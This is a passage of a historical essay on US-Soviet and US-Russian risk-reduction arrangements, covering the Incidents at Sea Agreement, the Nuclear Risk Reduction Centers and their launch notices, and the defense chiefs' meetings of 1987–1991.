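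The agreement was more political than this account may suggest. Edward Melanson, a captain on the American delegation, thought that only the Americans saw it as a technical matter. For the Soviet Navy it was a source of prestige, because it dealt one to one with the U.S. Navy and no other Soviet service had a similar relationship. This may explain why the Soviet officers worked so hard to save the agreement in 1984, and why they took the plain hospitality badly. Redden and Saunders name three conditions behind the agreement: fear that an incident would escalate, surveillance that had become similar on both sides, and détente, the thaw of the early 1970s. Détente was over by 1980, so it explains why the agreement was signed better than why it lasted.

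A harder objection is that such rules restrain only those who want to avoid an incident. Redden and Saunders argue that dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces result from Chinese motives, not a shortage of rules. Russian conduct has sometimes supported this argument. In April 2014 a Russian attack plane flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook*, and the commander of the Black Sea Fleet later said on television that the purpose was to show resolve. *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War* (Saradzhyan 2020) reports that Vladimir Putin called the flight "hooliganism" by commanders who had not told him. The agreement could not prevent the flight, though it gave the Americans a standard to cite and a meeting at which to complain.

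Others think such an agreement is now redundant. Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, quotes a head of the U.S. Navy who, asked about negotiating one with China, replied, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road". The current collision regulations date from October 1972, some months after the US–Soviet agreement, so the general law covers more than it did when that agreement was signed. But the collision rules do not deal with a gun crew that tracks a passing ship, or provide for a yearly meeting between admirals from the two navies. Lehman's examples suggest that this meeting accounted for much of the agreement's effect.

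### The agreement since 2022

The agreement appears to remain in force, but the reviews seem to have stopped. They had lapsed before, sometimes for several years. The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, and the last one on public record took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). In its message on underreporting, sent on 8 March 2022, the Navy still told commands to prepare for the next review, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

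A year later a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, and US forces had to bring it down. This was the first direct physical contact between the two militaries since the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023). In February 2026 the two governments agreed to restore high-level military communication, suspended since the autumn of 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). Restoring that separate channel does not by itself bring back the naval reviews.

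Russia still promotes the model. It has similar agreements with about ten other NATO members, including Britain, France and Norway, and has repeatedly offered one to Denmark. *Denmark Rejects Russia's Proposal on Preventing Incidents at Sea* (Kartashov, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, reports that the Russian embassy in Copenhagen announced in October 2026 that Denmark had refused to discuss the offer. The embassy complained that a Danish helicopter had come within 10 meters of a Russian warship in June. In September, a Russian corvette fired two red signal flares toward another Danish helicopter. Raynova notes that most of the later agreements expressly forbid ships to launch signal rockets toward the other side's aircraft.

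## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, from 1987 to today

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices in Washington and Moscow, have exchanged messages day and night since 1 April 1988, whereas the naval reviews brought officers together once a year. Most messages are notices that a treaty requires, such as the date and impact area of a missile test. The Centers do far less than their first sponsors wanted. They appear to be still exchanging launch notices, even though the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

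### From crisis center to message office

Much of the pressure for the Centers came from Congress. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), legislators told the Pentagon in September 1982 to suggest new ways of reducing the risk of nuclear war. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, also started a working group. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement for the United States.

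In 1983 the group proposed a center in each capital that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The staff would explain actions that the other side might misread and stay in close contact during an incident of nuclear terrorism. They would also hold a voluntary dialogue on nuclear doctrine, forces and activities. Gottemoeller and Zhukov date the group's interim report to several months before that autumn's crises, but the version Alberque and colleagues cite is from November. The crises seem to have strengthened the case for an idea that was already circulating, and the Senate resolution followed in 1984.

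Two members of the group worked out the details in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon, 1986). Foreign and defense ministers would meet every year to set the agenda. The Centers could host the yearly naval review, officers from the other side's embassy could visit under escort, and the two staffs would eventually plan together for nuclear terrorism. In a crisis, Blechman and Krepon expected leaders to rely on diplomats and the hotline while experts at the Centers passed along technical information. They did not want the Centers to settle disputes. They also saw a risk that Soviet officials might use the Centers to spread disinformation, gather intelligence or send mixed signals, but thought competent American officials could manage this.

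The Centers were negotiated only after US–Soviet relations improved. The Soviet government had refused to discuss confidence-building measures apart from an arms treaty, and in December 1983 it declined to schedule further talks on strategic weapons. At Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to have experts study the idea of such centers. After two informal meetings in 1986, the formal negotiations took three days, one in January 1987 and two in May. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, and Robert Linhard of the White House staff led the American side, and Ambassador Alexei Obukhov led the Soviet side, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987). At the signing on 15 September, Reagan called the Centers the first new direct channel between the capitals since the hotline, according to another Reagan Library document (1987).

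The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) has seven short articles. Each government staffs its own center as it sees fit, and representatives of the two meet at least once a year to discuss how the Centers are working. A protocol listed only two kinds of message for the Centers to carry, both launch notices that earlier agreements already required. The agreement dropped the dialogue on doctrine, the joint planning and the embassy visitors. According to the State Department, nobody intended the Centers to manage crises. One clause kept a little of the wider idea by letting either side send any other message as a sign of goodwill.

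Several American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had scaled back the plan to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov include among them Blechman, whose 1988 article on the agreement was titled "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk". As counterevidence, they cite CIA reports on the talks from 1986 and 1987. According to those reports, the American delegation proposed "various roles for such centers", including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on confining the Centers to nuclear matters.

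The CIA reports are good evidence about exercises. They suggest that Soviet negotiators turned down the kind of notice that might have helped during Able Archer 83. But they explain the other cuts less well. The Soviet position would not have excluded a dialogue on nuclear doctrine or a watch for nuclear incidents, since both are nuclear matters. The passages that Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote do not show whether the Americans asked for either, so both explanations may be partly right.

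Supporters had also lowered their expectations. Blechman and Krepon recommended that the Centers begin as a "clearinghouse" for information, and a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report said they might be better at avoiding crises than at managing them. The agreement looks much like the first phase of the Blechman–Krepon plan, without a commitment to the second.

### A launch notice, step by step

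The Centers soon had more notifications to carry. The State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) explains that the two older agreements left large gaps in the reporting of missile tests. The Accidents Measures Agreement covered only missiles fired beyond the launching country's borders toward the other country, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not require warnings to explain the danger. Neither required the Soviet Union to give notice of a missile that took off and landed on Soviet soil.

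Reagan had proposed in 1982 that each side announce every test of a long-range missile. Negotiators working on START, the treaty to reduce strategic arms, had already drafted very similar clauses. In mid-May 1988 the United States suggested taking this part out of the unfinished treaty, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), and the foreign ministers signed it as a separate agreement on 31 May. START took another three years. Because the launch agreement is separate and has no end date, it did not lapse when START and its successor, New START, expired.

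Suppose the U.S. Navy plans to test a missile from a submarine in the Pacific. At least 24 hours beforehand, Washington must send Moscow a notice with three pieces of information:

1. The planned date. The notice remains valid for four days, counting from that date. If the Navy postpones the launch within those four days, or cancels it, nobody has to send a correction.
2. The launch area. For a test on land, this is the area where the missile will take off. For a submarine, it is enough to name a sea or bay, or one quarter of the ocean, so the notice does not give away the submarine's position.
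3. The impact area. The sender gives coordinates for its corners, or the center and radius of a circle, and may make the area as large as it likes.

The agreement does not require the parties to state the hour of the launch or the type of missile. START later required them to state the type, along with technical details about the data the missile broadcasts in flight.

Staff at the American center put this information into a format that both governments have agreed on. In the original system, an operator first typed a message over a text line to tell a counterpart in Moscow that a notice was coming. The terminals had both Latin and Cyrillic keyboards, and a printer kept a record. The operator then sent the notice by fax over one of two satellite circuits, one Western and one Soviet. Encryption devices mixed the notice with random data from floppy disks, and each government delivered the keys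 through its embassy. The United States sold the Soviet Union the equipment for the Moscow center so that both ends used the same machines. In the mid-1990s the two sides agreed to replace the fax with file transfer, and the State Department opened a modernized center in October 2012, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The American center belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the Ministry of Defense. Each side writes messages in its own language, and the receiving side translates them. In Washington, staff translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the agencies that need them. A launch notice lets the crew watching for missiles match a launch they see to an area and date they already have.

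These messages move quickly because governments settled what to report, how far ahead and in what form when they negotiated the agreements, so staff only have to fill in the details. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the notices "in essence preauthorized", since nobody has to ask a superior whether to send one. In contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, officials had to decide what to admit while the other side was already asking questions. Goodwill messages still need a senior official's approval. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that an expanded network should include a special format for crises, which the receiving center would recognize as urgent. Proposals for AI incident lines also draw on this model.

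A launch notice cannot prove what a missile is carrying, so a government could announce a surprise attack as a test. Alberque and colleagues raise a similar worry about the Indian and Pakistani launch agreement, which allows several launches within one notice period. Regular notices can also make a false alarm look worse, because once every real test comes with a notice, an apparent launch without one looks more like an attack. The alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 would not have matched any notice, because there was no launch.

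In 1989, the two governments extended the system to a limited set of military exercises. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), which took effect in January 1990, required each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers every year. The agreement would not have covered Able Archer, which was a NATO headquarters exercise.

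### What the messages were about

In its first year, the American center exchanged about 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union under the launch agreement and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the two countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. By its tenth anniversary, it had handled 15,000 messages in support of nearly 20 agreements. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, produced more than 25,000 messages.

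Governments kept giving the American center new work. By 1997 it handled messages under European agreements on conventional forces and under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2013 it began exchanging notices about cyber incidents with Russia. In 2020 it used a similar European arrangement for the first time to report the SolarWinds hacking campaign. The State Department renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021. By 2023 it served 13 agreements and corresponded with more than 50 foreign partners.

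Jody Daniel, the center's director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov its message counts for 2017 to 2022. The totals below add up the six years.

| Agreement | Main subject | Received | Sent | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 5,223 | 7,669 | 12,892 | 39% |
| Vienna Document | Military forces and activities in Europe | 9,151 | 191 | 9,342 | 28% |
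| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, artillery and combat aircraft | 5,864 | 290 | 6,154 | 18% |
| Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed observation flights | 2,951 | 279 | 3,230 | 10% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and industry | 362 | 502 | 864 | 3% |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space launches | 209 | 372 | 581 | 2% |
| Two US–Soviet nuclear-testing treaties | Underground explosions | 48 | 48 | 96 | Under 1% |
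| Cyber arrangements | Cyber incidents | 20 | 6 | 26 | Under 1% |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 14 | 6 | 20 | Under 1% |
| Service and miscellaneous | Running the links | 49 | 27 | 76 | Under 1% |

Fifty-six percent of the center's messages fell under the three European agreements on conventional forces and observation flights, and nearly all of these were incoming. The center's total traffic is therefore a poor measure of how much Washington and Moscow communicated with each other. New START accounted for about 99 percent of the messages under the treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, or roughly 40 a week. The two testing treaties accounted for 16 a year.

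The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but by then the treaty was producing only a handful of messages a year through the centers. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, which ended another 500 to 1,000 messages a year. The treaty on conventional forces generated about 900 messages in 2022, but that traffic has probably ended too, since Russia left the treaty in 2023 and the United States suspended its participation.

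If message traffic under the remaining agreements had stayed at its 2022 level, the American center would still handle about 2,000 messages a year without New START and the conventional forces treaty, most of them from Europe under the Vienna Document. But its exchange with Moscow would shrink to a small fraction of what it was. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, New START notices had helped each side understand the other's movements of strategic forces. Launch notices cannot replace them because they cover missile tests and not the weapons that stay on the ground.

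The table has no row for the 1988 launch agreement. Its notices are either missing or counted under another heading, so nobody can work out from these figures how many messages continued after New START. The routine checks of the link must also be missing, because operators make contact every two hours, or more than 4,000 times a year, and the table lists only a few service messages.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov warn against treating the number of notices as a measure of safety. A high count shows that the link works reliably, but whether it reduces risk "depends on who reads the messages and how they react". They suggest timing how long a routine message takes to reach the right agency, which would at least test whether the Centers do their basic job. They still conclude that the Centers have been effective against miscalculation, though they concede there is little public evidence of cause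 and effect. Gottemoeller is close to the subject, since she was the chief American negotiator of New START and spoke at the opening of the modernized center as acting under secretary of state.

### A rocket in 1995 and an alert in 2001

Gottemoeller and Zhukov's best evidence comes from two incidents. In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket after notifying the Russian Foreign Ministry, following the usual procedure. For reasons that remain unknown, the notice never reached the Ministry of Defense or the early-warning crews. Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes he and his top commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear strike.

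Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the Russian center would have delivered the notice to the right people. This is plausible, since the center was already inside the ministry that failed to receive it. But the notice reached Russia and was then lost within the government, which no link between capitals can fully prevent. The 1988 agreement also would not have required a notice through the Centers, because Norway was not a party to it and a research rocket is neither an intercontinental missile nor one launched from a submarine.

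On 11 September 2001, after the attacks, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert. American officials wanted Moscow to know why, but the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the Centers instead. It gave the new alert level and added: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

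The goodwill clause allowed this sort of message, and it helped that the State Department had its own working line when the Pentagon did not. The message's effect is harder to judge. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush that day, and he offered help. Russian leaders could see the attacks on television, so they might well have understood the alert without an explanation. The Norwegian case is more worrying because the Russian crews had only a few minutes and no obvious innocent explanation.

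After 1995, the two governments tried to create a system that would help in those few minutes. Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information from their early-warning systems. A memorandum of June 2000 provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock. Each side would report the launches its own sensors detected, including some by other countries. If one side's satellites showed missiles that did not exist, its officers could have learned that the other side had seen nothing. That would have addressed Petrov's problem directly, although an officer who suspected an attack might not have trusted the other side's data.

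The joint center never opened. Talks stalled in 2001 when the Bush administration prioritized missile defense, and the two sides also argued over funding, liability and taxes. Russia refused to carry out a companion agreement on wider launch notices while the United States continued work on missile defenses with NATO. The Obama administration tried again with little success, and the effort ended after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

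Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined launch agreements last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the parties lack shared security interests. The 1988 agreement and the joint center fit this pattern well. Timing probably mattered too, since the governments signed the 1988 agreement as relations were improving and tried to set up the center while they were quarreling over missile defense.

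### The link since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended most American contacts with Moscow. Washington broke off a dialogue on strategic stability after three meetings under President Joe Biden, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). When Putin announced a special duty regime for Russia's nuclear forces, the United States postponed a missile test and did not change its own alert level. But New START messages continued. In 2022 the American center sent 1,182 and received 891, more than in 2021 but fewer than before the pandemic.

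In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine's defense. The United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June to encourage Russia to resume participation, but Russia did not. Both governments said they would keep exchanging launch notices under the 1988 agreement, and the operators continued to test the line.

In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before it launched a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice made American warning crews less likely to mistake the launch for something worse, and it also made the strike less risky for Russia. The Centers can help prevent a misunderstanding, but they do nothing to restrain a government that uses missiles or nuclear threats deliberately. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept this limit and point out that the Centers were not designed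 to deal with deliberate risks.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its central limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined and called for talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The offer covered the limits but not verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, so the notices might not have resumed even if Trump had accepted.

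The agreements on launches and strategic exercises remain in force. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues inferred that both governments were still complying with the launch agreement, since neither had accused the other of a breach. Their silence is weak evidence, because most information about compliance is confidential and a government may have reasons not to complain.

Stronger evidence came in August, when Russia responded to an appeal by the United States, Ukraine and 39 other countries for all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. The appeal was aimed mainly at nuclear powers, according to RIA Novosti's *US and 40 Other Countries Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). RT's *Russian Foreign Ministry Calls US Appeal on Missile Launches Groundless* (2026) reports that the ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unfounded and muddled.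 But the ministry also said the appeal was not addressed to Russia, because Russia already sends such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis. Russian officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but they said it publicly six months after New START ended, when the United States could easily have contradicted them.

The dispute also drew attention to gaps in the notification rules. In *US, Ukraine and 39 Other Countries Call for Advance Notice of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), Anton Shulga of Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service writes that Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, at least 13 times between 2017 and 2019. The 1988 agreement did not require notice of these tests because it covers only ballistic missiles. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 that asks its members to announce missile and space launches, does not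 cover cruise missiles either. Even for ballistic missiles, members have not always sent notices under the code. Russia stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying, and the United States began only in 2010.

As far as public evidence shows, the Centers still exchange launch notices, the yearly notice of a strategic exercise and frequent test messages. They may also exchange a few messages a year under the testing treaties. The two countries have stopped exchanging regular reports on their long-range nuclear forces, and no talks are under way that would restore them. In August an unnamed source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject.

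Representative William Keating introduced a bill in March 2026 to establish the American center by law as a 24-hour office with Russian and Mandarin linguists always on duty, according to congress.wiki (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* lists the bill and a Senate committee's request for a briefing on existing and possible risk-reduction measures with Russia and China.

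On 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), covers the subject in one sentence and does not mention launch notices or the Centers.

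## Meetings of military chiefs and defense ministers, 1987–1991

The agreement on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers omitted the dialogue on doctrine that Senators Nunn and Warner had proposed, but the two countries' senior officers and defense officials began one within three months of the signing.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, was in Washington in December 1987 for the summit at which Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. Frank Carlucci, the new defense secretary, had met him in Moscow in October and invited him to the Pentagon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Soviet Aide to See Pentagon Crisis Center*, Akhromeyev was to hold talks in Carlucci's office on 9 December and have a private breakfast the next morning with Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer. Crowe would then show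 him the National Military Command Center, which is in constant contact with American forces around the world. Its wall displays could show the positions of missile submarines, and a spokesman promised that staff would blank the displays for the visit.

The meetings soon became regular, and they continued after three of the four original participants had left their posts.

| Date | Place | Main participants |
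|---|---|---|
| 9–10 December 1987 | The Pentagon | Akhromeyev, Carlucci and Crowe |
| 15–17 March 1988 | Bern, Switzerland | Carlucci and the Soviet defense minister, Dmitri Yazov |
| Turn of May and June 1988 | Moscow, during the summit | Carlucci and Yazov |
| 5–11 July 1988 | Washington and four states | Akhromeyev and Crowe |
| Early August 1988 | Moscow and Sevastopol | Carlucci and Yazov |
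| 12–21 June 1989 | Moscow and bases across the Soviet Union | Crowe and Akhromeyev's successor, General Mikhail Moiseyev |
| 1–6 October 1989 | Washington, California, Arizona and North Carolina | Yazov and Carlucci's successor, Dick Cheney |
| 1–2 October 1990 | Washington | Moiseyev and Crowe's successor, General Colin Powell |
| 16–19 October 1990 | Moscow | Cheney and Yazov |

### From Bern to a program of contacts

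The first formal meeting of the US and Soviet defense chiefs opened with a dinner in a small castle outside Bern. The Soviets had said their officers would wear civilian clothes, so the Americans did the same. "This is not a negotiation," Carlucci said at the table, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carlucci Hails 1st Talks With Soviet Minister*. Later hosts kept the rule against negotiating, which let ministers discuss how they expected to fight without trading concessions. When Yazov came to the Pentagon in 1989, Cheney introduced a White House official as his "watchdog", whose job was to keep the talks from becoming negotiations.

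Gorbachev's government had adopted a doctrine of "reasonable sufficiency", under which it would keep only the forces it needed for defense. Before the Bern talks, The Harvard Crimson's *Carlucci, Soviets to Discuss Arms Policy* reported that the Pentagon wanted to know whether this meant actual reductions. *Carlucci still unclear on Soviet line* (Tarrant, 1988) recounts that Carlucci, the defense secretary, asked several times about the Soviet advantage in tanks and artillery. Yazov answered that the United States had more helicopters and combat aircraft in Europe. Carlucci came away unable to say how the new doctrine differed from the one under Leonid Brezhnev, which Soviet leaders had also called defensive.

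The two ministers made more progress on smaller matters. Yazov expressed regret for the killing of Major Nicholson and agreed to look into it, but he gave no official apology. The ministers favored visits between war colleges and agreed to experiment with ways of detecting nuclear weapons on ships. They also agreed that their forces should do more to avoid dangerous incidents, only a month after Soviet ships had bumped American ones in the Black Sea.

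Akhromeyev's tour of the United States that July began shortly after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard on 3 July. Crowe had explained the disaster to the press, and reporters asked Akhromeyev to compare it with the Soviet downing of flight 007. Akhromeyev said that Crowe had told him about the incident and that he "did not see fit to offer any military advice", according to Stars and Stripes. He may have wanted to spare his host embarrassment, but he also had good reason to avoid discussing flight 007.

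Akhromeyev said that he had spent dozens of hours talking with Crowe, who had explained how "the American mind became as it is", and that he had never read anything like it in a book. Crowe's *Selected Works of Admiral William J. Crowe, Jr., USN* (2013) records that on 11 July the two men announced both a schedule of contacts for 1988 to 1990, with visits by commanders, warships, historians, medical staff and athletes, and a joint working group on dangerous military activity, which would report to the two chiefs.

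The group had to determine whether American and Soviet units could reach each other fast enough to stop a dangerous encounter, and whether there were kinds of encounter that no existing agreement covered. The chiefs stated that they did not intend to replace the Incidents at Sea Agreement or the 1947 agreement on the liaison missions. Major General George Lee Butler led the American team and Major General Anatoly Bolyatko led the Soviet one. After nine months of work, the group produced the agreement on dangerous military activities, which Crowe and Moiseyev signed in Moscow on 12 June 1989.

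Crowe and Akhromeyev stayed in contact after leaving their posts. Akhromeyev, by then an adviser to Gorbachev, returned to Washington in July 1989 as Crowe's guest and spent about an hour with President George H. W. Bush, according to *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Cooper* (1989). Crowe, by then retired, went back to the Soviet Union from 17 to 25 March 1990. *Trip Report* (1990), by one of his companions, says he went partly to testify before the new Soviet legislature's defense committee.

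Their successors renewed the schedule. Cheney and Yazov agreed on further exchanges for 1990, and Powell and Moiseyev signed another plan on 1 October 1990, as Moiseyev told Bush in a conversation published by the National Security Archive. Two weeks after the signing, Gorbachev told Cheney that such visits "have become a norm" (National Security Archive, *Excerpt from Memorandum of Conversation*, 1990).

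### What the visitors saw

The tours took more time than the talks. Akhromeyev went to sea on a new aircraft carrier and visited a missile silo, a bomber base and a field exercise. A few weeks later, Soviet officers let Carlucci sit in the cockpit of their newest strategic bomber, which NATO called the Blackjack, and examine a MiG-29 fighter. At Sevastopol he toured a warship that no American had boarded before, according to a U.S. Navy officer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon chief touches new bases in Soviet, Turkish visits*.

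Crowe saw even more in June 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Crowe Sees Gorbachev as Visit Ends* (1989) lists a day aboard a guided missile cruiser, a nuclear submarine at Murmansk, a missile silo near Moscow, the Blackjack again and army exercises in Byelorussia. That October the Americans took Yazov to see Marines training near San Diego, F-16 fighters in Arizona and paratroopers at Fort Bragg. A year later, Soviet officers took Defense Secretary Cheney to Moscow's air defense command post, 65 feet underground and behind nine steel doors. The Los Angeles Times (1990) describes a dark control room with two large illuminated maps of Europe. The Pentagon had blanked the displays in a similar room for Akhromeyev's visit.

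Each side still controlled what its guests could see. Before Yazov's tour, a defense official told reporters that American openness would not extend to the B-2, the new radar-evading bomber, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Defense Minister to Tour U.S. Military Bases*.

The caution was reasonable, because visitors took notes. Carlucci and a companion sat in the Blackjack for more than 15 minutes, and the details soon appeared in *Aviation Week*. The article, copied on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files, describes a fighter-style control stick instead of the usual bomber's yoke, a separate ejection seat for each crew member and two tail cones that looked like warning devices. Like the officers of the liaison missions, the guests were collecting intelligence, but their hosts chose what to show them.

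American military personnel impressed the Soviet visitors most. At the end of his tour, Yazov named what had struck him in one word, "Soldiers." In an oral history, Edward Rowny, a State Department arms control adviser who was wary of easy agreements, recalls Akhromeyev telling him that he envied the American army's experienced sergeants, because Soviet officers had nobody comparable between them and their conscripts. After watching two fighters take off simultaneously from a carrier at night, Akhromeyev also told Rowny that he had witnessed "the impossible".

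A demonstration like that could deter an attack, but it was unlikely to reassure someone who already feared the U.S. Navy. During the same visit, Akhromeyev told Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of that navy, "You, you're the problem," and said that American ships and bases surrounded the Soviet Union. Trost repeated the remark to Soviet cadets in Leningrad in October 1989, in a speech printed as the Naval Submarine League's *Extract from Remarks* (1989). He told them that the United States depended on the sea for its trade and its allies, so its ships had to stay close to possible trouble. After more than a year of contacts, he understood the Soviet complaint but made no concessions, rejecting limits on carriers and on cruise missiles launched from ships.

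### What they said about doctrine

The best record of what Soviet officers said in private is a confidential memorandum by Rowny, *Akhromeyev Visit*, written later in July 1988. Rowny thought Akhromeyev's speech to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, was "long on generalization and short on specifics". Akhromeyev's answers to questions were more useful. When asked what the Soviet military was doing differently in its exercises, he replied that it used counterattacks to give politicians 20 days to find a political solution.

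Rowny pursued this with Akhromeyev and the officer accompanying him, Colonel General Chervov. Chervov said the problem was "to play to a tie". Soviet forces would have to stop a NATO attack and hit back, but not so hard that NATO had an excuse to use nuclear weapons. This explained something Carlucci had been unable to find out in Bern. Counterattacks require tanks, so Soviet leaders could sincerely call their doctrine defensive while their army looked as threatening as ever. Akhromeyev added that his forces would use "whatever force is necessary", which Rowny noted as ominous.

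Rowny also asked whether they really believed NATO would strike first. Akhromeyev said Soviet officers had learned this from childhood, and he spoke of the siege of Leningrad. He expected the attitude to change only with a new generation of commanders. Chervov was more hopeful, saying the trip had "caused the scales to drop off the eyes" of the senior officers who came along, but he admitted that the defensive doctrine was so far only a set of vague ideas. His praise for the trip may well have been a guest's flattery, but he had less reason to invent the admission, since it undercut what his government was telling the world.

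By October 1989 the conversations had broadened. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1989), the American record of Yazov's talks at the Pentagon, shows that Cheney proposed discussing how each country makes decisions on security, its strategy and future forces, and its defense budget. Powell, who had just taken over as chairman, sat across from General Achalov. They had once commanded opposing forces in Germany, 115 kilometers apart, and Powell used to keep a picture of Achalov on his wall.

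Yazov talked at length about scrutiny from legislators, a problem American officials knew well. The new Soviet legislature had begun to summon officials and ask why they needed more missiles when they already had so many. Its finance committee wanted to cut the defense budget in half. Cheney called public scrutiny a strength of the American system and asked for more detail on Soviet spending. The official Soviet defense budget was 77.3 billion rubles, against about $300 billion for the United States. Yazov attributed the gap to low Soviet prices and to conscripts who earned little more than the cost of a haircut and some cigarettes, and said nobody should conclude that his government was hiding anything.

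The two ministers disagreed about nuclear weapons. Yazov asked why the United States would not join the Soviet Union in promising not to use them first. Cheney answered that deterrence depended on the ability to use them and that he did not expect to see them abolished in his lifetime.

The same people could be just as stubborn when they did take part in arms control. At the 1988 Moscow summit, Carlucci and Yazov argued over whether START should limit cruise missiles launched from ships. At a state dinner, one of Gorbachev's civilian aides suggested to Akhromeyev that they set the issue aside so the treaty could go forward, and Akhromeyev replied, "Nyet!" Time's *The Summit's Good Soldiers* (1988) called this a perverse joint venture, in which soldiers on both sides frustrated leaders who wanted a better result.

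### What changed American minds

The participants usually praised the meetings, as guests and hosts tend to do. Comparing what American officials thought of the Soviet threat before and after the meetings is more informative.

Carlucci barely changed his view of the Soviet military. After the Bern meeting he said that there were "no visible signs of change in doctrine". In August 1988, after climbing into the Blackjack bomber, he said he saw no change in the structure of Soviet forces or in the money going into them. He still wanted to increase the Pentagon's budget by 2 percent after inflation.

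The Soviet Navy was sending fewer ships to distant waters by then, but the talks had not caused this change. In July 1988 Crowe confirmed the reduction and said it was probably to save money, according to Stars and Stripes. The navy's operations had peaked in 1984, before Gorbachev came to power and more than three years before the chiefs first met.

Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988 had much more effect, because he promised to reduce and reorganize Soviet forces without waiting for a treaty. Akhromeyev had given no hint of this in July. When reporters asked whether the Soviet Union might cut tanks on its own, he had replied, "Why should we do that unilaterally?" Either he did not know what Gorbachev would decide or he did not want to say. Either way, even a frank and friendly relationship with the chief of the General Staff was a poor guide to what the Soviet government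 would do five months later.

In March 1989, before he had visited the Soviet armed forces, Crowe told students at the Naval War College that Gorbachev's promised cuts would "virtually eliminate the surprise attack option" for Soviet ground troops if Gorbachev carried them out. He also warned that Gorbachev's clever appeals to public opinion were encouraging Europeans to discount the threat. He advised staying "watchful and wary" and waiting for deeds.

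Crowe's own trip three months later did not change this view. Gorbachev told him in the Kremlin that the tour showed a shift "from the notion of enemies to the notion of partners". Crowe said at a press conference that his talks with Soviet leaders had cleared up some misunderstandings. But once home, he said he still had "basically the same view", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Soviet Reforms, Crowe Remains Skeptical* (1989). He had watched Soviet officers practice defense in war games and exercises. But he thought superior numbers and large ammunition stocks make an army offensive, whatever it practices, and the Soviet Union still had both.

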